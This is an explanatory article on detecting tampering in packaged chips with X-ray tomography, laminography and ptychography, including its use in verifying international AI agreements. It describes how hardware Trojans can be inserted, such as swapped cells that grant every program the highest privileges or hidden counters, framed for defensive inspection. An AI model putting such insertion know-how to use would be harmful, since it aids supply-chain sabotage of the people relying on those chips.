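# X-ray and destructive imaging of packaged chips to detect tampering

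## What is inside a packaged chip and what counts as tampering

Physical inspection of a chip means imaging the inside of the finished integrated circuit and comparing the image with the intended design. The semiconductor industry developed the methods mainly for failure analysis and intellectual property lawsuits, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Their use to detect sabotage is more recent. Design and manufacture now mostly happen in different companies, often in different countries, and if the design has not been tampered with, the main dangers are outsourced manufacturing and transport, according to Puschner, Kison and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Engineers call a malicious change to the circuit a hardware Trojan. Puschner and colleagues date the first public discussion of the threat, by the US Department of Defense,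 to 2005.

Electrical testing can miss tampering. Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, and testing every possible input is impractical. In *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor gives the example of a circuit with 65 input lines, which has 2<sup>65</sup> possible inputs. At 100 million tests a second, trying them all would take centuries. A Trojan can also stay inactive during testing. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) describes one that consists of a counter and does nothing until the counter reaches its maximum. At a billion steps a second, a 56-bit counter takes a little over two years to get there.

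### From the package to the transistors

The package is the black or metal-capped object on a circuit board. It contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, and the rest of the package powers, cools and connects the die. *Fine Pitch Flip Chip Technology* (Perfecto, 2025) gives the dimensions of AMD's Fiji processor. Its die measures 23 by 27 mm and rests on a 28 by 35 mm interposer, a slab of silicon with its own wiring. The interposer rests on an organic laminate 54 mm square.

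In simpler packages the die lies face up, and bond wires a few hundredths of a millimetre thick run from its edge to the package. Most fast processors lie face down on solder bumps. In Perfecto's figures, the balls between package and board are 0.5 to 0.9 mm across and the bumps between die and laminate are 75 to 150 µm. Pillars of 10 to 100 µm connect dies to an interposer, and copper pads of 2 to 7 µm connect dies that are bonded directly to each other. A packaging roadmap from the engineers' association IEEE (2023) projects that the spacing of direct copper bonds will fall from 9 to 3 µm and that the largest package will grow from 3,000 mm² to more than 10,000 mm².

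On the die, the wiring lies between the bumps and the transistors. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, put the interconnect of a modern processor at more than 15 layers of metal, with vias linking each layer to the next. The top layers hold contact pads and broad lines. The wires get finer and denser closer to the transistors, and in the newest chips they end up only tens of nanometres apart.

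Designers usually build chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate, rather than drawing transistors one at a time. They place millions of these cells and close the gaps with filler cells that have no function. Puschner and colleagues examined a 28 nm test chip with 1,467,851 cells in 0.962 mm², or about 0.66 µm² per cell, and an older 90 nm test chip with 4.6 µm² per cell. The 28 nm and 90 nm labels name manufacturing generations, or technology nodes, and on recent chips such labels do not give the size of any one feature. At the density of the 28 nm chip, a die as large as Fiji's would hold some 950 million cells. The laminate is roughly a million times as wide as the finest wires on a current chip, so an inspector needs more than one instrument.

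### From design to package

A chip starts as code in a hardware description language. The design company writes part of it and buys the rest as ready-made blocks. Software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections but contains no geometry. Other software then places the cells and routes the wires to produce the layout, usually a GDSII file with the drawing of every layer. Up to this point, tampering could come from the block vendors, the designers or the makers of the software. Tampering at an early stage takes an attacker fewer resources and affects more products, since every product that reuses a compromised block is also compromised.

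The design company then sends the layout file to a foundry, a contract manufacturer, because most design companies own no advanced factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists who could alter the layout before the chip is made: someone who intercepts the transfer, someone who breaks into the foundry's storage, or a single employee with access to the files. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and prints the patterns onto a wafer that holds many copies of the die. A process engineer could also tamper with the chip by changing the fabrication recipe, which can alter electrical properties without any change to the layout, as *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes.

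An attacker at the foundry has the chip's geometry but not the designers' code. According to *T-TER* (2019), the attacker must still find empty space for extra gates, wire them together, and connect them to a signal worth attacking. Designers can make each step harder, but apparently not impossible. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest over layouts for a 7 nm process, in which 23 designers in four teams defended against three attackers. Even the best-hardened layouts kept some exploitable weakness.

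After fabrication, workers test the dies on the wafer, saw the wafer up, package the dies and test them again. A packaging house or a carrier cannot change a die's transistor layout, but it can put a different die or an additional one into the package. The attacker's position also affects how many chips are changed. An altered mask alters every die the foundry prints with it, whereas a swap in a warehouse may affect only one box. The supply chain for AI chips depends on few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. There are therefore few places to watch, and rival states depend on the same companies.

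### What counts as tampering

Tampering means deliberately making a finished chip's components, wiring or materials differ from what the agreed layout and manufacturing process specify. An image can show the difference but not whether it was deliberate, so borderline cases can be hard to classify.

Manufacturing defects also make chips differ from their design. Levi and Aeppli's team bought an Intel processor in a shop for about $50, imaged a piece of it, and found imperfect connections between wiring layers and rough edges on the copper, none of which was sabotage. The agreed design therefore has to include a tolerance, and deviations within it do not count as tampering. However, a saboteur can make a change look like poor workmanship. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes Trojans that consist of thinned wires or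 weakened transistors, so that the chip makes errors whenever the affected part is under heavy load. A deliberately thinned wire may look exactly like one from a bad batch. Comparing the wire's position across images of several chips can help tell them apart, because random defects are unlikely to affect the same critical wire on chip after chip.

A counterfeit involves a false claim about a part's origin. For example, a foundry may make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus without authorization. Imaging cannot identify these chips as counterfeit because they match the design exactly. However, an obsolete die under a forged label is both a counterfeit and a swapped die.

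The most consequential exclusion is malice in the design itself. If the design already contained a backdoor when the parties agreed on it, a chip with that backdoor matches the design perfectly. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is clean, as do Dorschel and colleagues. Baker and colleagues do not, and they separate three checks: that the manufactured chip has the claimed layout, that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist, and that the design contains no backdoor. Images can directly help with the first check, provided that the inspector has a golden reference, something to compare the chip with that everyone presumes is untampered.

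Agreement is harder when the parties are rival states. Baker and colleagues consider rules on large-scale AI, such as a duty to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before wide release. They call the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Neither is likely to hold back unless it can see that the other does, and neither wants to hand over its models and data. The AI chips could instead keep a signed record of what they ran, which the Verifier could check without seeing the underlying models and data. Both sides would have to trust the chips, because an altered chip could sign false records for the Prover or leak the Prover's secrets to the Verifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the cheating to come from well-resourced states, and use the United States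 and China as their example. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a supervising processor beside each AI chip, with a published design that inspectors could compare with physical scans of randomly selected chips. None of this is close to deployment, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues describe methods that rely less on the Prover's chips, such as external sensors and whistleblower programmes. States that trust no monitoring at all could still switch their chips off in front of foreign inspectors, but they would lose the economic benefit of running them (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

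### What an image has to resolve

Resolution is the smallest separation at which two features still appear distinct in an image. Experimenters measure it on test patterns, but their conventions differ. *Quantitative phase nano-imaging with a laboratory source* (2025) used a Siemens star, a wheel of gold spokes that narrow towards the hub to 200 nm, and took the width of the narrowest visible spoke as the resolution. If the gaps are as wide as the spokes, another laboratory could report twice that figure for the same image by measuring the distance between the centres of neighbouring spokes.

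A voxel is a small cube, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Its size is chosen when the image is computed, and people often mistake it for the resolution. If an instrument blurs detail across a distance of 100 nm, two copper wires that are each 40 nm wide and 40 nm apart appear as one thick wire. Recomputing the image with 5 nm voxels instead of 20 nm ones produces 64 times as many voxels, but the wires still appear as one. Large voxels do limit the resolution, though. With 100 nm voxels, the gap disappears however sharp the instrument is.

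We can sort alterations by the trace they leave. The sizes below are orders of magnitude and vary by chip.

| Alteration | Trace | Detail the image must resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or swapped die | New outline, different bond wires or bumps | About 0.1 mm for the outline, 10 µm or less for the finest joints |
| Changed wiring | Missing, moved or additional wires and vias | About 1 µm in the top layers, tens of nanometres in the lowest |
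| Added cells | Working cells where the layout has filler, and wires leading to them | Under 1 µm to see a cell, tens of nanometres to see its vias |
| Replaced cells | Same outline, usually a different pattern of vias | Tens of nanometres |
| Changed material only | Different doping, identical shapes | No resolution is enough without contrast between the materials |

Criminals have already used an extra die. In *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) used X-ray images, among other evidence, to analyse a 2011 fraud in which about 40 forged bank cards held two chips, one from a stolen card and one that sat between it and the payment terminal. A swapped die is harder to spot if it has the same outline and bump positions as the original, because a coarse image then shows no difference and the inspector has to examine the wiring.

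Added cells show up both among the transistors and in the interconnect, because adding them changes the placement and routing of a layout, as *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains. Replacing cells can leave the wiring unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues replaced two cells in the 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, with cells that have the inverse function, and the existing wires still fitted. In the altered design, which they did not manufacture, every program runs with the highest privileges. They distinguish cells by comparing the positions of vias, and treat two vias as the same if they are closer together than half the node's minimum feature spacing. An image has to locate each via at least that precisely, and even then some pairs of cells with different functions look alike from the back of the chip.

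Changes of material are the hardest kind of tampering to detect by imaging. Doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements, determines how silicon conducts, and an attacker who changes it can make a transistor misbehave without altering its shape. Some electron-microscope methods make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniformly good images of this kind across an entire die would be costly and hard to obtain.

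Whatever trace the tampering leaves, the comparison can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm over an untouched spot, and a false negative is an altered spot that passes. Suppose a chip has 1,000,000 cells, an attacker has replaced 10 of them, and the software flags 110 cells, of which 8 are altered and 102 are not. The false negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is 102 in 999,990, or about 0.01%, but 93% of the alarms are false, and a person has to check every alarm. The inspection still catches this attacker, because one confirmed replacement is enough to reject the chip. An attacker who needs to replace only two cells, as in the Ibex design, has a 4% chance that both go undetected if the misses are independent, and a much higher chance after choosing cells that look alike.

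## X-ray tomography of the unopened package

X-rays pass through plastic, silicon and thin metal, so a laboratory can look inside a package without opening it. Electronics companies routinely do this to find manufacturing faults. An inspector looking for tampering can use the same machines, but they show the package much better than the die.

### From absorption to a three-dimensional image

An X-ray source on one side of the package sends out photons, the material in between absorbs or scatters some of them, and a detector on the far side records the rest. For photons of a single energy, the loss follows the attenuation law:

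I = I<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−μt</sup>

Here I<sub>0</sub> is the number of photons that enter, I is the number that come straight through, t is the thickness of the material, and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which depends on the element, its density and the photon energy. The US standards institute NIST publishes tables for calculating μ for all elements up to uranium. At 60 kiloelectronvolts (keV), an energy that ordinary inspection tubes produce, μ is about 1.43 per millimetre for copper and 0.075 for silicon. A millimetre of copper therefore lets through e<sup>−1.43</sup>, or 24%, of the photons, and a millimetre of silicon lets through 93%. Solder is mostly tin and absorbs more than copper. The joints and wires therefore stand out in an X-ray image, and the silicon is faint.

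A single view, or projection, superimposes everything along each ray. The logarithm of the measured loss, −ln(I/I<sub>0</sub>), equals the sum of μ times thickness over the materials the ray crosses. Each detector pixel gives only this sum, so views from other angles are needed to locate the material along the ray. Suppose a slice of the object has four cells, with attenuation 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Horizontal rays give the sums 5 and 1, and vertical rays give 4 and 2. A slice with 3 and 2 above 1 and 0 would give the same four sums. But a diagonal ray through the top left and bottom right cells gives 5 for the real slice and 3 for the other.

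Tomography computes a three-dimensional image from hundreds or thousands of X-ray projections taken over at least 180° (*Augmented laminography, a correlative 3D imaging method*). The software usually does this by filtered backprojection, which spreads each projection back through a grid of voxels along the rays that produced it. Contributions from all angles overlap where there was a solder ball and spread thinly elsewhere. Filtering the projections first removes the halo that this smearing would otherwise leave around every object. Iterative methods start from a guess at the image, compute the projections it would produce, and correct it until they agree with the measured ones. These methods can give better images, but Wang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *PSF-Informed Reconstruction*, consider them still far too slow and memory-intensive for routine use.

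Most laboratory scanners magnify without a lens. The rays fan out from the source, so an object close to it casts an enlarged shadow on a distant detector. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to object. Sharpness depends mainly on the size of the spot that emits the X-rays, since a wide spot casts a shadow with soft edges. Microfocus tubes reach a resolution of about 1 µm, according to *An Overview of Non-Destructive Testing Methods for Integrated Circuit Packaging Inspection*. A smaller spot emits fewer photons, so scans take longer. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* that this is why most X-ray tomography at nanometre scale takes place at synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays.

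### Flat objects and laminography

Tomography needs views from all around the object, but a package is a thin plate, which is much harder for X-rays to penetrate edge-on than face-on. For example, if a 54 mm wide copper layer in the laminate of the Fiji processor is 20 µm thick, it transmits 97% of 60 keV photons face-on. Edge-on, a ray running along the layer must cross 54 mm of copper, and fewer than one photon in 10<sup>33</sup> gets through. Raising the energy improves penetration but weakens the contrast of everything else.

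Laminography avoids the edge-on views by tilting the axis of rotation. The plate lies flat on a turntable whose axis makes an angle θ with the beam. In *Synchrotron radiation computed laminography for polymer composite failure studies* (Xu, Helfen and colleagues, 2010), θ = 90° is ordinary tomography, and at θ = 0° the beam crosses the plate from only one direction. At angles in between, the beam crosses the plate at the same slant throughout the turn, and its path through the material is the plate's thickness divided by cos θ. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes a synchrotron microscope near Chicago with a 20° wedge under the turntable, which sets θ to 70°. The rays then cross 2.9 times the plate's thickness in every view, and the copper layer in the example would still transmit 92% of the beam.

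The drawback is missing data. *Theory of dichroic X-ray tomography and laminography* (2021) gives the example of a sample made of uniform sheets perpendicular to the axis. Every projection is the same, so the data don't show the depth of any sheet. Real layers have edges and holes, which help, but the image still smears along the depth direction. *LaminoDiff* (2026) describes how this smearing makes one layer of a multilayer circuit board leak into the next and makes it hard to tell whether a via is continuous. A larger θ leaves less data missing but does not always give a better image. Xu and colleagues scanned a composite panel 1 mm thick at 45° and 65° and got a cleaner image at 45°, because at 65° more of the surrounding material moved in and out of the beam as the panel turned.

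Software can fill part of the gap with prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues list design drawings among the kinds of knowledge that engineers have built into reconstructions, and *LaminoDiff* proposes a generative method. Such approaches are risky for detecting tampering, because a reconstruction that relies on the intended design could show an intact via where a saboteur has removed one, though they may be fine for a factory looking for voids in solder. An inspector would do better with assumptions that hold for any circuit, such as upper and lower limits on the material's properties. *Theory of dichroic X-ray tomography and laminography* cites work in which such limits reduced the artefacts.

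### What a package scan shows

A flat X-ray image is enough to show the lead frame (the metal carrier inside simpler packages), the orientation of the die and the layout of the bond wires. According to *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015), only a three-dimensional image reveals cracks in the die, a die surface that has come loose from the material around it, and reworked bond wires. The paper puts the time for such a scan at one to two hours. An extra die, like the one in the forged bank cards that Ferradi and colleagues analysed, shows up mainly through the metal wires or bumps it needs for its own connections.

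X-ray scans can also show solder joints. *Tofu*, a paper on reconstruction software, includes a laminography scan of an ordinary DDR3 memory module whose dies sit on solder bumps. The source was 85.5 mm from the module and the detector 1,629 mm beyond it, giving a magnification of 20 and an effective pixel size of 10 µm. The scan took 2,048 projections at four seconds each, about two and a quarter hours of exposure, and the image showed voids inside the bumps. The same image would also show missing, additional or differently placed bumps, which could be a sign of a swapped die.

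Better resolution is available, but not for a large package in a single scan. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that commercial tomography tools typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm. They conclude that the semiconductor industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide captures all 54 mm of Fiji's laminate, each voxel is 27 µm across, which is small enough for balls and bumps but too coarse for the smallest pillars. To see more detail, the operator has to zoom in and scan one region at a time.

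At 300 nm an ideal scan could show the broad wires at the top of the interconnect, but not the fine wiring, the standard cells or the transistors. A smaller X-ray spot alone would not change that, because X-rays that pass easily through the package give almost no contrast in fine wires. A copper wire 100 nm thick absorbs about 0.014% of the photons at 60 keV. The number of photons that reach a pixel fluctuates randomly by about the square root of the count. By a common rule of thumb, a feature is clearly visible when its contrast is five times this noise, which for this wire takes more than a billion photons per pixel. At 10 keV the same wire absorbs 1.9%, and about 70,000 detected photons per pixel are enough. But at that energy a silicon die 0.7 mm thick lets only about 0.4% of the photons through, before the beam has crossed any of the package.

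For some packages, infrared imaging is a cheap additional check against a swapped die. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths around 1,000 to 1,100 nm. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) used lightly modified digital cameras and 1,070 nm lamps to photograph chips on their circuit boards through the exposed back of the die. At 1.67 µm per pixel, images of a touchscreen controller 3.9 mm wide clearly showed the memory blocks and data converters but not individual logic gates. The method needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon bare, so any metal lid would have to come off first. It would detect a die with a different floor plan but not a few replaced cells.

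### A laboratory instrument for finer wiring

Fonseca and colleagues at NIST get finer detail by placing the X-ray source very close to the chip's wiring. Their instrument is a converted scanning electron microscope. Its electron beam, focused to less than 100 nm, strikes a 100 nm layer of platinum directly on the back of the sample, and the platinum emits X-rays from a spot of about the same size. The spot is 10.26 µm from the middle of the wiring and the detector is 256 mm away, which gives a magnification of about 25,000. Each 75 µm detector pixel therefore covers 3 nm of the chip. Nakamura and colleagues, who built the earlier version, chose platinum partly because one of its X-ray lines, at 9.4 keV, is just above the energy at which copper starts to absorb much more strongly. This makes copper wires contrast well with the silicon dioxide around them.

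The new part is the detector, a commercial model with 2,068 by 2,162 pixels covering about 155 by 162 mm. A sensor layer turns each photon into an electric charge, and circuitry behind each pixel counts the charges. The previous detector had 240 superconducting pixels within a disk 10 mm across. It caught far fewer photons but measured the energy of each one, which let the team keep only those from the platinum spot.

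The sample was a copper logic circuit from the 130 nm node. Preparation left only six circuit layers, 3.32 µm thick in total, and thinned the silicon behind them to 8.6 µm. A plate of glassy carbon supported the sample. The team scanned an area of roughly 25 by 10 µm from seven angles between −22.5° and 22.5°. The detector is wide enough to catch rays across another 33.5°, so the data cover 78.5° in all. The missing angles make the expected resolution in depth about 1.6 times worse than within a layer.

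The reconstruction clearly shows wires 160 nm wide. Its resolution was 77 nm, which the team measured by splitting the data in two, reconstructing each half separately, and finding the scale at which the two images stopped agreeing. Other measures gave similar values. The scan took just over 10 hours, against about 240 hours for the same region with the earlier detector. (The paper also gives the earlier time as 210 hours, which better fits its claim of a twentyfold speed-up.) The new scan collected 40 billion photons instead of 1 billion, and less than two hours of data would have been enough for a comparable image. The reconstruction took about 24 hours on a computing cluster, or about one hour on a workstation with a simpler model of the X-ray source. It used no prior knowledge of the circuit, as an inspection for tampering requires.

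Fonseca and colleagues expect a better electron column to improve their resolution by another factor of two, to around 40 nm, which is close to what is needed for the lowest layers of current chips. But their method scans only a tiny area and does not work on a chip in its package. Nikitin and colleagues used the far brighter beam of a synchrotron to resolve 50 nm features in a scan of about one minute. Their sample was a bare piece of circuit measuring 2 by 2 by 0.2 mm, and they also imaged only a small part of it, 20 µm across. Ptychography, which computes the image from diffraction patterns, resolves even finer detail at synchrotrons.

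### What "non-destructive" means

People who work on chip imaging often call a method non-destructive when it merely leaves the imaged region in place. An inspector who wants to return the chip needs more than that. In this account an inspection is non-destructive only if it meets three separate conditions:

- Package intact: nobody has opened, cut or thinned the package or disturbed its connections.
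- Die intact: nobody has removed material from the die or added any.
- Chip usable: the chip still meets its specification, has kept its stored data or can get them back, and can return to service.

Package tomography meets the first two conditions. The NIST scan violates all three, even though the X-rays themselves removed no material. Unsoldering a chip from a board leaves the die whole but disturbs the connections, so the package no longer counts as intact. Laminography can sometimes avoid this by scanning the flat board with the chip in place. A memory that has lost its contents but accepts new ones is still usable if the owner has a copy, but if it held a secret key that nobody can load again, the chip fails the usability condition.

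Whether a chip can be used again after inspection also depends on who has handled it. Huang points out that strangers handle a chip on its way to and from inspection, so someone could alter it after the scan. An owner who suspects this will not put the chip back into a data centre, even if it still works.

### Radiation damage

Whether the chip still works after tomography depends on the X-ray dose, the energy deposited per kilogram of material. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram. Older papers use the rad, a hundredth of a gray. X-rays knock electrons loose in a transistor's insulating layers. Most of the electrons escape, but some of the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped. The trapped charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches, and thicker insulators trap more of it. X-rays can also drive out the charge that flash memory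 stores as data on an insulated piece of silicon.

Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories*, measured the doses in a commercial inspection machine. A two-dimensional X-ray inspection delivered 15 to 20 Gy and a tomography scan 150 to 200 Gy. The first errors appeared at 75 to 150 Gy in 48 nm NAND flash and at 250 to 450 Gy in 250 nm NOR flash. They report no corrupted data after normal scans of either type, although the tomography test they describe in detail was on a NOR chip. The NAND chips seem to have little or no safety margin during tomography. Some memories are even more sensitive. In flash that stores three bits per cell, Gadlage, Kay and colleagues (2013) found errors at 0.5 Gy, after a few seconds of X-ray inspection.

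Permanent failure usually takes longer than those errors in stored data. Dogan and colleagues scanned chips repeatedly and tested them between scans. At a tube voltage of 120 kV, one old Intel flash chip (400 nm) failed temporarily after a total of 3 hours and 45 minutes of scanning, and permanently after two more hours. At 60 kV, two chips of the same type still worked after 7 hours and 45 minutes, though one took about ten times as long to erase. A newer 150 nm flash chip and four reconfigurable logic chips (FPGAs) from the 90 nm and 45 nm nodes hardly changed. This suggests that newer chips tolerate scanning better, but the team tested only 16 chips and did not measure the absorbed dose. *Minimising radiation doses*, an industry paper, lists approximate damage thresholds of 150 to 700 Gy for microprocessors and 150 to 500 Gy for working memory (DRAM).

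The most relevant measurement for AI chips comes from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to put data centres in orbit. The team exposed Google's Trillium AI chip to a proton beam. Stress tests of its stacked high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 20 Gy. All other tests, including complete AI workloads, ran correctly up to 150 Gy, the highest dose they tried, on a single chip. These doses do not carry over exactly to X-ray inspection, which uses a different kind of radiation on a chip that is switched off. But an unfiltered tomography scan like the one Sharma and colleagues measured would deliver seven to ten times the dose at which the memory irregularities began.

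A thin metal filter in front of the source greatly reduces the dose. It stops the low-energy photons, which cause much of the damage and mostly would not cross a thick package anyway. In Sharma and colleagues' measurements, 0.3 mm of copper cut the dose rate from 3.85 to 0.19 Gy per minute at the same tube settings. At that ratio, a scan of 150 to 200 Gy would come down to 7 to 10 Gy, below the level at which problems appeared in Google's memory tests. The filter also removes some photons that the image needs, so the scan may have to run longer, which would add back some of the dose. Filtering does not help with imaging fine wiring, which shows up best near 10 keV, close to the 12 keV that was the most damaging of the four photon energies Sharma and colleagues compared.

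*Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021), from the chip maker NXP, calls X-ray inspection invasive and recommends keeping the total dose, including any repeat inspections, far below 1 Gy. All the tomography doses above exceed that limit, even with the filter. NXP also advises electrical tests after every exposure, which would catch a chip that has already failed or drifted out of specification, but not necessarily one that will wear out sooner. Dogan and colleagues left the question of early wear for future work. A state would want an answer before handing over expensive AI chips for scanning, ideally from a batch of the same model that has run for months after a scan.

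## Ptychographic laminography of a chip's wiring

The finest wires on a chip absorb too few X-rays for a package scanner to show them. Ptychography instead measures how far the material shifts the X-ray wave. At 6.2 keV, the energy used for several of the best chip images, a copper wire 100 nm thick absorbs about 1% of the photons and shifts the wave by about 2% of a wavelength. Where the shifted wave overlaps with an unshifted one, the two interfere, which can change the brightness by around 10%. An algorithm then computes the image from the interference. Combined with laminography, in which the chip turns about an axis tilted to the beam, ptychography gives a three-dimensional image of the wiring in a chosen part of a flat die. The combined method needs a synchrotron and, in experiments so far, a bare die that has been thinned or cut up.

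### From diffraction patterns to an image

The beam has to be coherent, meaning that the waves across its width keep in step. Most of a synchrotron's output is not coherent. At the Swiss Light Source near Zurich, only a few per cent of the X-rays were usable before a recent rebuild, and the operators had to filter out the rest. A lens narrows the beam to a spot, usually between one and ten micrometres wide. A detector several metres behind the chip records a diffraction pattern, the bright and dark patches that form where waves from different parts of the spot reinforce or cancel each other. There is no lens between the chip and the detector because no current lens can resolve structures this small, according to *New X-ray world record*, an account by the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs the Swiss source.

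*State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early two-dimensional example. The experimenters thinned a 110 nm-node chip to 10 µm by etching its back, then moved it through a beam 10 µm wide in steps of about 3.5 µm. The beam spots overlapped, so each point of the chip lay in about six of them. In 70 minutes the experimenters recorded almost 12,000 patterns over an area of 500 by 290 µm. The image had a resolution of 40 nm, but it was a single view, so all the layers of wiring appeared on top of one another.

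The overlap makes up for the detector's inability to measure a wave's phase, which is its position in the cycle of crests and troughs. The detector only counts photons, and the count is proportional to the square of the wave's amplitude, or strength. If the phases were also known, an inverse Fourier transform would turn each pattern back into an image, but without them different objects fit the same pattern.

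Suppose a spot covers two pixels of an object, with values 3 and 1. The diffraction pattern of two pixels consists of the square of their sum and the square of their difference, here 16 and 4. Swapping the two values gives the same pattern. The spot then moves by one pixel, so that it covers the 1 and a third pixel with value 2. The new pattern is 9 and 1, which fits 1 and 2 in either order. If all values are positive, the shared pixel must be 1 or 3 to fit the first pattern and 1 or 2 to fit the second. It is therefore 1, and the three pixels are 3, 1 and 2.

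The edge of the spot also helps. Levi and Aeppli explain that two small points produce the same pattern wherever they lie in a wide beam. If the beam comes through a slit, the points' pattern mixes with the slit's, and the mixture changes when the points move.

A real scan has millions of unknowns or more, and the algorithm finds them by repeated correction. Let O(r) be the object's effect on the wave at position r, P(r) the wave in the spot, r<sub>j</sub> the position of spot number j, and I<sub>j</sub> the pattern measured there. F stands for the Fourier transform, which describes how the wave spreads on its way to the detector, and F<sup>−1</sup> for its inverse. The algorithm starts with a guess for O and P and repeats four steps:

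1. Compute the wave just behind the object: ψ<sub>j</sub>(r) = P(r − r<sub>j</sub>) · O(r)
2. Compute the wave at the detector: Ψ<sub>j</sub> = F[ψ<sub>j</sub>]
3. Keep the computed phase but replace the amplitude with the measured one: Ψ′<sub>j</sub> = √I<sub>j</sub> · Ψ<sub>j</sub> / |Ψ<sub>j</sub>|
4. Transform back, ψ′<sub>j</sub> = F<sup>−1</sup>[Ψ′<sub>j</sub>], and find the object that best fits all the spots together: O(r) = Σ<sub>j</sub> P*(r − r<sub>j</sub>) ψ′<sub>j</sub>(r) / Σ<sub>j</sub> |P(r − r<sub>j</sub>)|<sup>2</sup>

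The asterisk means that the phase changes sign. Step 4 uses the overlap by averaging, at each point, over all the spots that cover it, with more weight for the spots that were brightest there. The same formula with O and P exchanged corrects the estimate of the beam, so nobody has to know the beam exactly beforehand. The loop runs until the computed patterns agree with the measured ones. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography*, use a version of step 3 that doesn't force an exact match, because photon counts fluctuate randomly and an exact match would copy that noise into the image.

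The loop produces one view of the chip. Its phase gives the total shift along each ray, just as absorption gives a sum along each ray in a package scan. Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, write the view as O = e<sup>−k(A + iD)</sup>, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, D is the refraction added up along the ray, and A is the absorption. The experimenters then turn the chip slightly and scan it again, and tomography combines the views. For *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) scanned a 16 nm-node chip from 2,000 angles, with about 200 patterns per angle and 0.1 seconds per pattern, for a total of 11.1 hours of exposure. The software ran 1,000 rounds of the loop for each angle, which took about four hours on ten graphics processors.

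### What limits the resolution

Fine detail deflects X-rays through wide angles, so the detector has to catch the outer part of the pattern. The pixel size of the image is

p = λz / (Nd)

where λ is the wavelength, z is the distance from chip to detector, N is the number of detector pixels across the pattern, and d is the width of one of them. Kang and colleagues had a wavelength of 0.2 nm, a distance of 5.23 m, and 512 pixels of 75 µm, which gives 27 nm. Moving the detector closer makes p smaller, but the image only improves if enough photons reach the outer pixels.

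Few X-rays scatter to wide angles, because scattering weakens steeply as the angle increases. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues forecast that 10,000 times as many coherent X-rays would improve their resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same measuring time. This is consistent with the number of photons needed growing as the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, since (19/2)<sup>4</sup> is about 8,000. On that rule, making the resolution twice as fine takes 16 times as many photons, and the chip absorbs 16 times the radiation dose.

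Movement also blurs the image. The first ptychographic tomography at the Paul Scherrer Institute, in 2010, reached a resolution of only about 150 nm because the scanning stage was not steady or accurate enough. The institute's later instruments use laser interferometers to track the sample's position relative to the beam optics to within nanometres.

A thick sample causes a different problem. Step 1 of the loop assumes that the wave goes straight through, so that the effects of all the layers multiply. But a pattern of lines 4 nm wide with 4 nm gaps deflects X-rays of 0.2 nm wavelength by 0.2/8 = 0.025 radians. The deflected wave drifts sideways by 25 nm for every micrometre it travels, so it reaches the next layer of wires at a different place from the one the formula assumes. The thickness over which the assumption works is called the depth of field. It shrinks with the square of the resolution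 figure, as Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, because finer detail deflects the wave further and also leaves less room for error. According to *Chip Scan*, depth of field limited the resolution to 12 nm in a scan of about 4 µm of wiring. At 4 nm and the same wavelength, the depth of field would be a ninth as large, or less than half a micrometre.

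### The Intel pillar and the 16 nm chip

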